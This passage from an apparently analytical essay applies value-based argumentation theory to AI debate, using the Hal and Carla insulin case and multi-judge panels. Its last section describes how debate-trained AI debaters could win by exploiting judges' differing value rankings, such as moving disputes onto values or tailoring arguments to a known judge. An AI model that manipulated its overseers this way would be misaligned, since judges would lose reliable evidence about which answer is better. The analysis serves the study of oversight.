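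Bench-Capon's 2003 paper generalizes this observation into a shortcut. An attack succeeds only if the attacker's value ranks at least as high as the target's, so each value along a path of successful attacks ranks no higher than the one before it. Such a path cannot leave a value and later return to it, because that value would have to outrank itself. When tracing attacks back from an argument, one can therefore stop as soon as a value reappears after a different one.

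### Three or more values

With two values, only the chain immediately before an argument's own chain matters, because the next one back repeats the original value. A third value removes this limit. Consider four arguments about an epidemic:

- Leave: people should be free to leave their homes. This promotes liberty.
- Spread: people who leave home will spread a deadly disease. This promotes life.
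- Vaccinate: the government should seize a company's vaccine and give it to everyone. This promotes life.
- Seizure: the vaccine belongs to the company, and the government must not take it. This promotes property.

The two-value rule can fail when there are three values. Suppose Seizure attacks Vaccinate, Vaccinate attacks Spread, and Spread attacks Leave. Leave follows a chain of two, so the rule would make it objectively acceptable. But for a judge who ranks property above life and life above liberty, Seizure defeats Vaccinate, so Spread survives and defeats Leave. Leave is accepted under the other five rankings. Bench-Capon makes the same point with a cycle of seven arguments, where an argument that the two-value rule would protect loses under one of the six rankings.

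If no argument has more than one attacker, a corrected rule works for any number of values. An argument is objectively acceptable exactly when it has an odd-numbered position in its own chain and every chain further back has an even length, until a value repeats. Leave fails this test because Seizure, further back, forms a chain of one argument, which is an odd length.

Judges can also agree on a conclusion, such as Leave, without agreeing on a complete ranking. Anyone who ranks life above property accepts Leave, wherever they rank liberty.

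An argument can still survive every ranking of three values. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, give an example about a city development project, with two arguments each for sustainability, economics and traffic. One traffic argument, T, has a single attacker, a sustainability argument S. Defeating T would take three things:

1. S's attack on T must succeed, so sustainability must rank above traffic.
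2. The other sustainability argument attacks S, and an economic argument must defeat it, so economics must rank above sustainability.
3. The other economic argument attacks this one, and the remaining traffic argument must defeat it, so traffic must rank above economics.

These preferences form a circle, so no ranking contains all three, and T is objectively acceptable.

### The insulin case with six arguments

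Bench-Capon's fullest treatment of the insulin case uses six arguments:

- a (life): Hal was justified, because people may use others' property to save their own lives.
- b (property): Hal must compensate Carla by replacing the insulin.
- c (life): Hal may take the insulin even if he is too poor to replace it, because nobody should die of poverty.
- d (property): Poverty is no defence against a charge of theft, even for a starving person who steals food.
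- e (life): Hal endangers Carla's life by using her insulin.
- f (life): Nobody should save their own life by endangering someone else's.

Arguments b and e attack a, since b makes Hal's justification conditional on compensation and e is based on the danger to Carla. Argument b also attacks e, because Carla is safe if Hal replaces the insulin in time. Argument c attacks b, and d and f both attack c. Argument a attacks d and f, since an unlimited right to save one's own life would override both.

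If a judge ranks life first, the attacks of b on a, b on e, and d on c fail. Nothing then defeats e, so the judge accepts it, and e defeats a. With a gone, nothing defeats d or f. Because f defeats c, nothing defeats b either. The judge therefore accepts the set {b, d, e, f}.

For a judge who ranks property first, c's attack on b and a's attack on d fail, so the judge accepts b and d immediately. Argument b defeats a and e, and d defeats c. Once a is rejected, no remaining argument defeats f, so the accepted set is {b, d, f}.

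Arguments b, d and f therefore hold under both rankings. Argument e holds only if life comes first, and a and c hold under neither ranking. The rule for cycles helps explain why b holds, because b follows a chain of four life arguments in a cycle of five, where e attacks a, a attacks f, f attacks c, c attacks b and b attacks e. In this case even a judge who ranks the two values equally accepts {b, d, f}.

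Bench-Capon concludes that Hal may take the insulin only if he can and does replace it before Carla needs it. Even a judge who puts life first rejects the argument from saving Hal's life, because Carla's life is at stake too. Ranking life above property does not help Hal against an argument that also promotes life.

### What a missing argument can change

Now suppose Carla is a pharmacist who does not have diabetes. Hal no longer endangers her life, so Bench-Capon removes e and leaves everything else as it was. The results change completely for judges who put life first:

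| Argument | Life first, with e | Property first, with e | Life first, without e | Property first, without e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | rejected | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| b | accepted | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| c | rejected | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| d | accepted | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| e | accepted | rejected | – | – |
| f | accepted | accepted | rejected | accepted |

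Without e, the accepted sets are {a, c} and {b, d, f}, which share no arguments, so judges who disagreed only about e now disagree about all five remaining arguments.

Argument e has this effect even though judges who put property first reject it. Those judges accept {b, d, f} with or without e. Adding e changes only what the other judges accept, by giving them a reason, based on their highest value, to reject a. So an argument can be necessary for agreement even if some judges reject it.

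The omission is legitimate in this example because the facts of the case have changed. But if Carla did have diabetes and nobody had thought to mention the danger to her, the judges would face the same five arguments. They would seem to have an irreconcilable conflict of values when they were only missing an argument.

Leaving out an argument can also make judges agree. Bench-Capon's 2003 version of the case begins with three arguments: that Hal was justified because he had to save his life, that it is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights, and that Hal does not infringe them if he compensates her. The compensation argument attacks the property argument, which attacks Hal's justification. With only these three arguments, every judge accepts that Hal was justified.

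The next two arguments, about Hal's poverty, leave this agreement intact. Bench-Capon then adds an argument about the danger to Carla, which attacks Hal's justification. The compensation argument attacks the danger argument, because Carla is safe if Hal replaces her insulin. But the compensation argument rests on property, so it cannot defeat the danger argument for a judge who puts life first. That judge now rejects Hal's justification while a judge who puts property first still accepts it, so they agreed earlier only because nobody had raised the danger to Carla.

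The way someone draws the attacks matters as much as the list of arguments. In the 2002 version, compensation is an objection to Hal's justification, and in the 2003 version it is a defence of it. Dunne and Bench-Capon include the danger to Carla in their version, but Take attacks it instead of the other way round, because Hal's death is certain without the insulin and the danger to Carla is only potential. The claim that saving his own life justifies Hal in taking the insulin has a different fate in each version:

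| Version | Life first | Property first |
|---|---|---|
| Dunne and Bench-Capon, four arguments | accepted | accepted |
| Bench-Capon (2002), six arguments | rejected | rejected |
| Bench-Capon (2002), without e | accepted | rejected |
| Bench-Capon (2003), with the danger to Carla | rejected | accepted |

Every possible pattern appears across these versions. None of them is obviously unreasonable, and the theory gives no way to choose between them, because it starts from arguments and attacks that everyone has already accepted. Whether a conclusion holds under every ranking therefore depends on which arguments people have raised and which attacks they recognize between them. The same is true of an AI debate, because the judge reads only the arguments that the debaters chose to include.

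### Facts and disputed facts

Most people who tell the story of Hal and Carla add that Hal checks that Carla has plenty of insulin before he uses any. Every judge must rank fact above all other values, so this argument defeats the argument that Hal endangers Carla for everyone. In the 2003 version, judges who put life first then accept Hal's justification again, so both rankings give the same result and the fact resolves what looked like a conflict of values.

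Adding facts does not increase the number of rankings to check, because only rankings that put fact first count. Life, property and fact have six possible rankings, but only two put fact first.

Suppose someone disputes the fact, so that one argument is that Carla has plenty of insulin and another is that she does not. These arguments attack each other and both count as fact, so each ranking now has two accepted sets. Under the 2003 version, a judge who puts life first accepts Hal's justification only if Carla has plenty of insulin. A judge who puts property first accepts it either way, because compensation is enough to answer the danger argument.

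The factual dispute therefore matters to only one kind of judge. Two judges who both put life first can also reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about Carla's supply. Bench-Capon concludes that people who want to persuade others should settle such facts before arguing about values. This is good advice when the facts can be settled, but people often have to act before they know them, as Hal did.

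It can also be hard to tell whether an argument is purely factual. In the pharmacist case, Bench-Capon considers the objection that other diabetics may rely on Carla's stock. The reply is that she has plenty for everyone. A further argument attacks this reply on the grounds that Hal could not have known how much she had. Bench-Capon treats both the reply and the argument against it as factual, so b, d and f again hold under both rankings.

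But Carla's shelves may be full even if Hal doesn't know it. His ignorance undermines the reply only if his justification depends on what he knew at the time, and whether it does is a moral question. Someone who thinks that only actual consequences matter could accept every fact about the case and still deny that this attack succeeds. Labelling the argument as factual lets it defeat other arguments regardless of the values they promote, so mislabelling it could impose a moral view on every judge.

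### The cost of checking every ranking

Finding the accepted set for one ranking is fast, but k values have k! strict rankings (k × (k − 1) × … × 1). Ten values have 3,628,800, which a computer checking a million rankings per second would finish in under four seconds. Kim and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic when they call it impractical to check every ranking even for ten values. But fifteen values would take the same computer about two weeks, and twenty would take about 77,000 years. Dunne writes in *Tractability in Value-based Argumentation* that frameworks with fifteen or more values occur naturally.

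Dunne and Bench-Capon show that, even without checking each ranking separately, a method that is always fast is unlikely to exist. Such a method would also quickly solve the satisfiability problem, a standard hard problem that asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables meets a list of conditions.

The proof turns such a problem into a value-based framework. Each variable becomes a cycle of four arguments with two alternating values. Two of the arguments survive if one value ranks higher, and the other two survive if the other value does, so each ranking makes every variable true or false. Each condition becomes an argument that attacks the same final argument. A condition is met when a surviving argument from one of the cycles defeats the condition's argument. The final argument is therefore acceptable under at least one ranking exactly when some choice of true and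 false meets all the conditions.

Deciding whether an argument is acceptable under at least one ranking is NP-complete. Deciding whether it is acceptable under every ranking, which is called objective acceptability, is coNP-complete. One ranking under which the judge rejects the argument disproves objective acceptability, but there is no known way to give a similarly short proof that no such ranking exists.

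Dunne and Bench-Capon also consider whether accepting an argument depends on how judges rank one pair of values, so that some judges who rank the pair one way accept the argument and no judge who ranks it the other way does. Knowing this would be useful in a disagreement, but it appears to be even harder to compute in general, and they think looking for such pairs is probably not worth the effort. It can still be easy in small disputes, and the insulin case has only one pair to consider.

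Kim and colleagues looked for kinds of disputes that are easier to check. They disproved Dunne's conjecture that checking is fast if no more than two arguments share a value. The conjecture fails even for frameworks where only one attack runs between arguments with the same value. Checking does become fast if the arguments can also be divided into two groups so that no argument attacks another in its own group. A dispute between two sides that never attack their own arguments has this form. The cycle of three attacks does not, because any division into two groups puts two of its arguments together, and one of them attacks the other.

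Checking whether a conclusion holds under every ranking is also easy for a broader class of frameworks. The class is defined using a graph that joins two arguments whenever one attacks the other or they share a value. If the graph's treewidth, a standard measure of how far it is from being a tree, stays below a fixed limit, the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the framework.

Dunne draws a graph of the values, with an arrow from one value to another whenever an argument for the first attacks an argument for the second. If this graph is a tree, only the order of directly connected values matters. A tree of k values has k − 1 connections, and either value in each connected pair can rank higher, so there are at most 2^(k−1) cases to check. For fifteen values, this is 16,384 cases instead of about 1.3 trillion possible rankings. If the values form a single line, the number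 of cases grows with roughly the square of k.

### Possible rankings and actual ones

Checking every possible ranking may be unnecessary. Dunne and Bench-Capon point out that a particular legal or political dispute involves few audiences, even if it involves many values. A panel of twelve judges holds at most twelve complete rankings, so finding what they all accept takes at most twelve runs of a fast procedure. The hard problem of checking every possible ranking arises only if the conclusion must hold for people whose rankings are unknown.

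The difficulty is then learning the judges' rankings, which Dunne and Bench-Capon suggest inferring from the arguments each person accepts. If someone accepts both Owner and Take, although Owner attacks Take, they must rank life above property. A few well-chosen questions about which arguments a person accepts might reveal most of their ranking, provided that the person agrees with the questioner about which arguments attack which.

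A conclusion can also be tested against only the rankings that fit what a panel has said. Bench-Capon and colleagues define an audience by the preferences it has expressed, and then consider every complete ranking compatible with them. If everyone on a panel ranks life above property but nobody has said anything about liberty, three of the six rankings of these values remain possible. In the epidemic example, Leave holds under all three. This approach is probably more realistic than assuming either a complete ranking or no preferences, since people tend to have firm views about some pairs of values and none about others.

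A conclusion that holds under every possible ranking will also hold for anyone who later joins the panel, as long as the new person has a strict ranking and brings no new arguments or values. Agreement among the current judges doesn't guarantee this. Bench-Capon connects this kind of conclusion with Perelman's idea of a universal audience, whose agreement is a matter "not of fact, but of right". But the formal result is weaker than that, since even a false statement passes the test if nobody has replied to it.

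The test can also be too strict. A sound conclusion can fail because of a single ranking that almost nobody would defend, such as one that puts convenience above life. An argument that is only subjectively acceptable may therefore still be right.

Limiting the test to rankings that people actually hold removes these vetoes, but it makes the result depend on whose rankings are included. A panel of nineteenth-century slave owners might all have ranked their property above other people's liberty. They could have agreed on every argument and attack and still all accepted a wrong conclusion.

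## One debate read by judges with different rankings

AI debate can be combined with value-based argumentation by replacing the single judge H with a set of judges, one H_r for each ranking r that someone on the panel holds.

A literature search up to December 2026 found no paper that combines AI debate with value-based argumentation. The model below and its results are therefore original analysis, except where a source is named, and nobody has tested them with human judges.

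### A judge for each ranking

H_r judges a transcript in three steps:

1. List the arguments in the transcript and the attacks between them.
2. Delete the attacks that fail under r and work out the accepted set.
3. Output 1 if the accepted set contains an argument for Alice's answer, and 0 if it does not.

The judges agree on the facts and on which arguments conflict, so they all carry out step 1 in the same way and differ only in step 2. If the ranking is complete and no cycle of attacks lies within a single value, step 2 is fast, so H_r is the kind of limited judge that the theory of debate allows.

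The nearest precedent is a footnote in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, where Kovařík and Carey (2019) suggest treating the judge as a parameter J that can change the legal answers, the rules, when the debate ends and the payoffs. H_r is a simple case in which only the payoffs change. Different rankings would also change τ, the function that measures how far an answer is from the truth, but their model holds τ fixed. For the question "Which restaurant should I go to?", they suggest that τ could measure how dissatisfied the person would be at each restaurant. If two people with different tastes have to eat together, each needs a separate τ, and the debate no longer has a single error to minimise.

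Kovařík and Carey also consider Dung's argumentation frameworks but call them "less relevant" to AI debate, because the frameworks deal with reasoning in which people can retract claims, and because they take the arguments and their structure as given, while Kovařík and Carey want to study how arguments relate to the world. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, likewise point out that argumentation theory takes as given which arguments defeat which. Taking this as given matters less when the aim is to isolate differences in values, since the model is supposed to hold everything else fixed. It is still a limitation, because someone has to decide which statements attack which, and the insulin case showed how much can depend on that decision.

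Recent work could help fill in the model. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) relates Dung's frameworks to debates between language models. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) measures the values expressed in AI-generated debates by giving each piece of argument a distribution over ten basic values, such as security and hedonism. A similar method could supply the function val, which assigns each argument the value it promotes, but the method would often return a mixture of values, and val allows only one.

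### Winning judge by judge and winning before all judges at once

Suppose Alice makes a statement x and Bob makes a reply y. The claim that Alice can win before every judge could then mean either of two things:

- **Judge by judge:** ∀r ∃x ∀y H_r(q, x, y) = 1. For every ranking, Alice has a statement that wins before the judge with that ranking, whatever Bob replies.
- **All at once:** ∃x ∀y ∀r H_r(q, x, y) = 1. Alice has one statement that wins before all the judges, whatever Bob replies.

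In a longer debate, x is a whole strategy, which tells Alice what to say after each of Bob's possible moves.

If Alice can win before all the judges at once, she can also win before each judge separately, because she can use the same statement each time. But being able to win before each judge separately doesn't guarantee that she can win before all of them at once. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a flood wall, and the question mentions an objection, River, that the wall would stop people from going down to the water when they like. River promotes liberty. Alice supports the wall and can make only one statement before the debate ends. She can choose Lives, that the wall will prevent drownings, or Homes, that it will prevent damage to houses. Lives and Homes each attack River, and River attacks both, because the town can't both build the wall and leave the bank open.

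One judge ranks life above liberty and liberty above property. The other has the opposite ranking.

| Alice's statement | Life > liberty > property | Property > liberty > life |
|---|---|---|
| Lives | Alice wins | Alice loses |
| Homes | Alice loses | Alice wins |

Alice has a winning statement for each judge, but no statement that wins before both. Bob can't win before both either, because each of Alice's statements persuades one of the judges. With a single judge, by contrast, either Alice or Bob can always force a win, because the debate has a fixed length and both sides see every move.

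Winning before all the judges at once is equivalent to winning an ordinary debate before one strict judge, who rules for Alice only if every H_r does. The existing theory therefore still applies, as long as the panel is small enough to check. But if Alice loses, this shows only that Bob can always leave at least one judge unpersuaded, which is weak evidence that his answer is better.

The two claims differ in whether Alice can use a different strategy for each judge. If she knows which judge she faces, she can, so it is enough to have a winning strategy for each one. If she doesn't know, or if several judges will read the same transcript, she needs a single strategy that works for all of them.

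In *Planning for Persuasion*, Black, Coles and Hampson study a similar problem, except that the persuader is unsure which arguments the opponent knows, rather than how a judge ranks values. In their example, the opponent knows only objection b with probability 0.4, only objection c with probability 0.5, and both with probability 0.1. Preparing only for b is sure to work only against an opponent who knows just b. Answering b and c together at the start works only against an opponent who knows just c, because the answer to c gives the opponent material for a new argument that defeats the answer to b. The best plan is to answer b first and hold back the answer to c until it is needed. This fails only against an opponent who knows both objections, so it succeeds with probability 0.9.

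A strategy that wins before every judge corresponds to what Black and colleagues call a conformant plan, one that succeeds however the uncertainty turns out. When no such plan exists, they look for the strategy with the highest probability of guaranteed success. For a panel, the equivalent would be the strategy that wins before the largest share of judges.

Holding back an answer works because the opponent's moves reveal what the opponent knows. *Generating Policies for Persuasion Dialogues* (Daub, 2018) extends this with policies that update the persuader's beliefs after every move. In preliminary results, these policies did at least as well as the fixed sequences on every problem and better on some. A judge in the basic debate game says nothing until the verdict, so Alice gets no such clues about the judge's ranking. Kovařík and Carey mention an extension in which the judge asks questions,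 which could well reveal the ranking.

### Longer debates

Alice can persuade both judges to support the wall if she is allowed two statements. For the judge who puts life first, Lives defeats River. Nothing is then left to defeat Homes, so this judge accepts Homes too, despite ranking property last. The other judge also accepts both statements, because Homes defeats River and leaves nothing to defeat Lives.

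This example extends to any number of judges. Suppose each of m judges ranks a different value above liberty and all the others below it, and Alice has one argument for each of these m values. She then needs m statements to persuade the whole panel, although one would be enough for any single judge. The number of rankings grows much faster than m, but a transcript never needs more statements than there are arguments. The city development example from Kim and colleagues has six rankings, each with a different pattern of defeats, and a transcript containing its six arguments covers them all.

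Kovařík and Carey's results on debate length support the same conclusion. They study a simplified game called feature debate, in which each debater makes N statements, each truthfully revealing one feature of the world. If the answer depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal them all, and the debate favours the truth. If it depends on N + 1 features, the error can be as large as possible in the worst case. Suppose one judge's verdict depends on three features about safety and another's depends on three different features about cost. A debater would need three statements to inform either judge fully, but six to inform both.

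The two debaters' burdens are also unequal. Kovařík and Carey describe "unfair" questions, in which one side has to establish many points and the other only has to avoid helping. One example is whether K features are all present. When they are, the honest debater has to reveal each one, while the dishonest debater can talk about something else. A debater who has to persuade every judge is in a similar position, because the opponent only has to keep one judge unconvinced.

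Longer debates also conflict with the rule from Irving and colleagues that "agents which switch arguments admit defeat and lose". A strict judge could penalise Alice for adding Homes after Lives, even though she never changed her answer. Relaxing the rule would let her address the whole panel, but it would also let a dishonest debater try one argument after another. People may also struggle with the extra length. Irving and colleagues worry about a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only about three at a time.

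### Agreement for incompatible reasons

In the flood wall debate, the statements meant for different judges support one another. They can also conflict. In the insulin case with a cycle of three attacks, Replace attacks Owner, Owner attacks Take, and Take attacks Replace. Take promotes life and the other two promote property. Suppose Alice answers that Hal may take the insulin and gives Take as her reason, Bob replies with Owner, and Alice replies with Replace. The judges' accepted sets change as follows:

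| Transcript so far | Property first | Life first |
|---|---|---|
| Take | {Take} | {Take} |
| Take, Owner | {Owner} | {Take, Owner} |
| Take, Owner, Replace | {Take, Replace} | {Take, Owner} |

Both judges accept Take, but the property-first judge accepts it because Hal will replace the insulin, a reason the life-first judge rejects. The same pattern occurs in every cycle of three attacks in which exactly two arguments share a value.

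Alice must say Replace or lose before the property-first judge. But the life-first judge then hears her make an argument that her own answer defeats. Since one exposed flaw is enough to lose a debate, Bob could win before the life-first judge by pointing out that Alice has contradicted herself, even though that judge agreed with her answer before she said Replace and still does.

H_r avoids this problem because it checks only whether the judge accepts an argument for Alice's answer, but human judges might also hold the arguments they reject against her. It may be better for debaters to say whom each argument is for. Alice could say that anyone who puts property first should note that Hal will replace the insulin. The life-first judge would then have no reason to count Replace against her. Irving and colleagues suggest something similar for uncertain evidence. Debaters would state their confidence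 in each point, so an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it.

The table also shows a problem with treating one path as evidence about the whole tree of arguments. The path is good evidence for the judge the debaters were trying to persuade, but perhaps very poor evidence for anyone else. With one judge, Bob's silence suggests that he had no better reply. With several, he may have had a strong reply for life-first judges and kept it back because he was trying to persuade a judge who puts property first. A life-first judge who reads the transcript can't tell whether no such reply exists or Bob left it out because it wouldn't have persuaded the property-first judge.

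The judges' agreement may be shallow. Kampik and Nieves (2025), in *Disagree and Commit*, measure the similarity of two people's positions as the share of the arguments under discussion that both accept or both reject. If only Take is under discussion, the two judges' similarity is 1. With all three arguments, it is 1/3, because they agree only on Take.

In a larger example from Kampik and Nieves, three agents accept the sets {a, d}, {b, d} and {a, c, d}. The agents share only d, but if the group adopts {a, d}, their similarity to the group's choice is 1, 1/2 and 3/4. Kampik and Nieves look for the choice that makes the lowest similarity as high as possible, and call that lowest similarity the degree of minimal agreement, which is 1/2 here. They also calculate how the degree of agreement would change without a particular value. Removing the value that b promotes raises it from 1/2 to 3/4,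 so that value is a major source of the disagreement.

Kampik and Nieves argue that partial agreement is often enough for a group to commit to a decision, provided its members are likely to stand by it. This is true of many decisions, including Hal's, since he only needs to know whether he may take the insulin. But agreement is easier to upset when it rests on different reasons. One principle they use guarantees that a person can keep an accepted set of arguments if no new argument attacks any of them. For the guarantee to cover both judges of Hal's case, a new argument would have to attack none of Take, Owner and Replace. If it turns out that Hal cannot afford to replace the insulin, the property-first judge will reject Take, and the judges will no longer agree.

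The judges' different rankings also matter for training. Both judges would reward the answer that Hal may take the insulin, but they would give opposite verdicts if asked next whether he owes Carla anything. A system trained only on their agreement about the first question has no way to predict this disagreement.

### Answers that name a ranking

Alice could instead say how her answer depends on the ranking. In the version of the insulin case where Carla is a pharmacist without diabetes, Alice could say that Hal was justified if life outranks property. For the flood wall, she could say that the town should build it unless liberty outranks both life and property.

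Two judges who would vote differently on the wall should still give the same verdict on the conditional answer. Whether a judge with a given ranking would accept the wall depends only on the arguments and attacks, which all the judges agree on. The judges are now deciding what follows from each ranking, and that question has one right answer for a given set of arguments.

Bob can test a conditional answer by naming a ranking that meets its condition but makes its conclusion fail. Suppose Alice says the town should build the wall whatever people value, and Bob names a ranking that puts liberty first. Alice then has to defend the wall to a judge who applies that ranking. She can't, because River defeats both Lives and Homes under that ranking.

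The test also makes the debate shorter. Bob names r, Alice says x, Bob replies y, and the judge computes H_r(q, x, y). Alice can win this game exactly when she can win before each judge separately. One extra move by Bob therefore replaces all the statements she would need to persuade the whole panel at once. In the insulin case, she would say Replace only if Bob named the property-first ranking, so she would never have to say it to a judge under whose ranking her own answer defeats it.

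The disadvantage is that the judge may have to apply someone else's ranking. H_r does this by following a procedure, but a person who ranks life first may find it hard to judge fairly on behalf of someone who ranks property first.

Bob can also introduce an argument Alice left out, such as the danger to Carla if she does have diabetes. In Bench-Capon's fullest version of the case, that argument makes Hal's justification fail under both rankings. Naming a ranking would not have exposed the omission, because the conditional answer was correct for the arguments Alice had given.

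In *AI safety via debate*, Irving and colleagues make the related suggestion that judges reward debaters who admit ignorance, if they can show that it is justified. In the holiday example, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To defeat this argument, Bob would have to point out an advantage of Bali that isn't offset by an advantage of Alaska that the judge considers incomparable with it. In the flood wall debate, he could show that the wall will have gates, so people can still reach the river. If true, this defeats River for every judge without anyone having to compare life with liberty.

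Saying that two options are incomparable is different from saying that the better option depends on the judge's ranking, though. A judge who cannot compare life with liberty has a gap in their ranking, which Kim and colleagues' definition of an audience allows. For that judge, Lives and River defeat each other and neither clearly wins. A judge who firmly puts life first would reject Alice's claim that the options are incomparable. So two judges can disagree about whether two options are comparable but should agree about which rankings favour which option.

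Debaters could use either kind of answer to avoid the question. Irving and colleagues warn that debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. They think people would notice if debaters admitted ignorance so often that debate became useless, but might not notice that a debater should have admitted ignorance if the opponent could not show this.

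The danger is greater with values, because "it depends on your values" is nearly always true when a question involves enough of them. Alice could also say that the town should build the wall if the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it. She could never lose with that answer, but nobody would learn anything from it.

Judges could reduce the problem by requiring debaters who give a conditional answer to name the values involved and state the conclusion under each ranking. They could also reward precision. "Build the wall if life outranks liberty" is true but covers only three of the six rankings. "Build the wall unless liberty outranks both life and property" covers all six, since it means building under four and not building under the other two. If Bob gives the more precise answer and Alice cannot refute it, he should win. But precision shouldn't be the only criterion, because a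 condition that lists dozens of unusual rankings could be precise and still useless to the people who have to decide.

Even a good conditional answer leaves the choice of ranking to someone else. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how a model should respond to disagreement from whose judgments should define success. It distinguishes Overton pluralism, in which a model presents a range of reasonable views, from steerable pluralism, in which it adopts a specified one. A conditional answer combines elements of both, because it sets out the alternatives and lets the reader choose one by supplying a ranking. It doesn't settle whose judgments should define success, because someone still has to decide which rankings are worth including.

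### Theories with a single target

Recent theoretical work still mostly assumes that there is one right answer to learn. Heckett and Conitzer design rules for a single decision-maker, who gets a fixed utility from each debater's victory in each possible state of the world. In their main example, a politician is deciding whether to raise the minimum wage and wants to know whether past increases went with higher or lower productivity. They assume the politician can measure this objectively. A politician who cared more about the incomes of the lowest paid might want the other debater to win on the same evidence, so a rule that works perfectly for one politician could fail for the other.

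In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026), Lechner, Pathak and colleagues examine how debaters could learn what a judge wants from a series of verdicts. They assume that "our true preferences are encoded by a function", f, which is hard for people to compute. In their model, the debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one is real. This resembles uncertainty about a judge's ranking, and the set could consist of the judges H_r. But only one judge in the set is real, and each judge determines exactly one correct answer to every question.

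Their model allows different judges to reach the same answers while accepting different arguments for them, much as both judges accept Take in the insulin case. It does not allow two judges to give different answers and both be right. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007) start from the opposite assumption, that for questions about what to do "there is no right answer for all agents".

Lechner and colleagues consider verdicts that differ from the true judge's, and find that a few of them can cause many extra mistakes. For any constant d above 1, there are problems in which the best learner makes at most d mistakes if every verdict is correct, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each attempt, k wrong answers add only about k mistakes, plus a smaller term. If most judges on a panel put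 life first and their ranking counts as the true one, every conflicting verdict from a property-first judge counts as wrong. With d = 10, five such verdicts could lead to about fifty mistakes.

This worst case allows the wrong verdicts to follow any pattern. Verdicts from a judge who ranks property first would follow a consistent pattern, which a learner might be able to recognise. Adding the judge's ranking to the question would restore a single target, because the right answer would then depend only on the question and the ranking. But training a system this way would require finding out how each judge ranks the values at stake, and many judges will not have decided.

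## What debaters gain from differences between judges

Debate training rewards debaters for winning, and when judges rank values differently, a debater can sometimes win because of those differences rather than because it has the better answer. It can turn a question it is losing on the facts into one about values, fit its arguments to a judge whose ranking it knows, or give a panel one message that persuades just enough of its members. None of these tactics requires a false statement, so the usual defence of relying on the opponent to expose lies may not be enough.

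### Moving a dispute onto values

Suppose Alice argues that a hospital should require its staff to have a flu vaccination because this will save patients' lives. Call this argument Require. It promotes life and, as long as nothing attacks it, every judge accepts it. Bob can object in two ways:

- Resign: so many nurses would leave that more patients would die. This promotes life.
- Choice: staff should decide for themselves what goes into their bodies. This promotes liberty.

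If Bob says Choice, Alice also has two possible replies:

- Infect: unvaccinated staff could pass a fatal infection to patients. This promotes life.
- Transfer: staff who refuse can move to jobs away from patients, so they remain free to choose. This promotes liberty.

| Arguments added to Require | Life first | Liberty first | Status of Require |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | accepted | accepted | objectively acceptable |
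| Resign | rejected | rejected | indefensible |
| Choice | accepted | rejected | subjectively acceptable |
| Choice, then Infect | accepted | rejected | subjectively acceptable |
| Choice, then Transfer | accepted | accepted | objectively acceptable |

Bench-Capon gives rules for how an argument's status can change in a two-value dispute when someone adds one argument that attacks one other. The new argument can make an objectively acceptable argument indefensible only if it promotes the same value, as Resign does. It can attack the argument itself or another argument that protects it. An attack from the other value, such as Choice, can at most reduce the argument to subjectively acceptable.

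This limit also holds with more values and more objections. If a judge ranks life above every other value, no argument based on another value can defeat an argument based on life. A judge like this who accepted Require before Bob spoke will still accept it after any number of objections based on liberty, property or fairness. An objection based on facts can still defeat a life argument, because every judge ranks facts above life.

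Choice is a much easier objection to find than Resign. Resign requires evidence that nurses would leave and that patients would die as a result, while Choice requires only a value that the policy burdens, and almost every policy burdens some value. If Bob can't refute Require, he loses before every judge by saying nothing, but if he says Choice and Alice has no good reply, he wins before every judge who ranks liberty above life. Kenton and colleagues rewarded each side with its share of the votes. Under that rule, saying Choice raises Bob's reward from zero to the share of such judges on the panel. Training would then teach debaters to bring in a competing value whenever they can't refute a claim.

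Choice is an honest objection to compulsory vaccination, and many people consider it a serious one. But a strict ranking ignores how much of each value is at stake, so for a judge who puts liberty first, a complaint that staff would lose ten minutes of their lunch break would defeat Require just as well. Most people would give that complaint little weight, so the incentive is probably weaker with human judges than in the formal model.

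Alice can restore agreement only with a reply based on liberty or fact. Infect may be true and important, but it won't win back the judges she has lost, because they put liberty first. If she has no reply like Transfer, she can still answer conditionally that the hospital should require vaccination unless liberty outranks life.

It could also help to require debaters to say whether an objection denies a claim or only outweighs it. Bob would then have to admit that he isn't using Choice to dispute the number of lives saved. The judge could still vote for him, but anyone who read the verdict would know that it depended on how the judge ranked values and that Bob hadn't refuted Alice's claim about lives.

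An argument is easier to defeat if some judges already reject it because of how they rank values. In the earlier tax example, judges who put equality first accept Grants, the proposal to subsidise new firms, and judges who put enterprise first reject it because of Cut. If someone adds an equality objection to Grants and nobody answers it, judges who put equality first reject Grants too. It is then indefensible, although neither attack would have worked on every judge. Unanimous rejection therefore doesn't show that anybody refuted the argument on grounds that all the judges share. Asking the judges for their reasons, rather than only counting their votes, would show whether their grounds differ.

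Bench-Capon's rules also allow a debater to rescue an indefensible argument. Flat is the argument that charging every household the same amount promotes equality, and Burden is the reply that it makes society less equal. An unanswered enterprise argument against Burden would make Flat acceptable to judges who put enterprise first, even though no benefit to business could make Burden false. This attack would work only if the judges mistook a reason to tolerate inequality for evidence that there was none. The opponent should point this out, and a sensible rule would let only facts or other equality arguments count against Burden.

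### Fitting arguments to a known judge

Knowing a judge's ranking can decide a debate in the formal model, as the flood wall example showed. Persuasion experiments give some idea of how much this knowledge helps with real people, although they usually involve one persuader with no opponent.

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 900 people for 600 short debates on American political and social questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received a profile with the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows the odds that participants ended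 up agreeing more with their opponent, relative to debates between two people without profiles.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a profile | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without a profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
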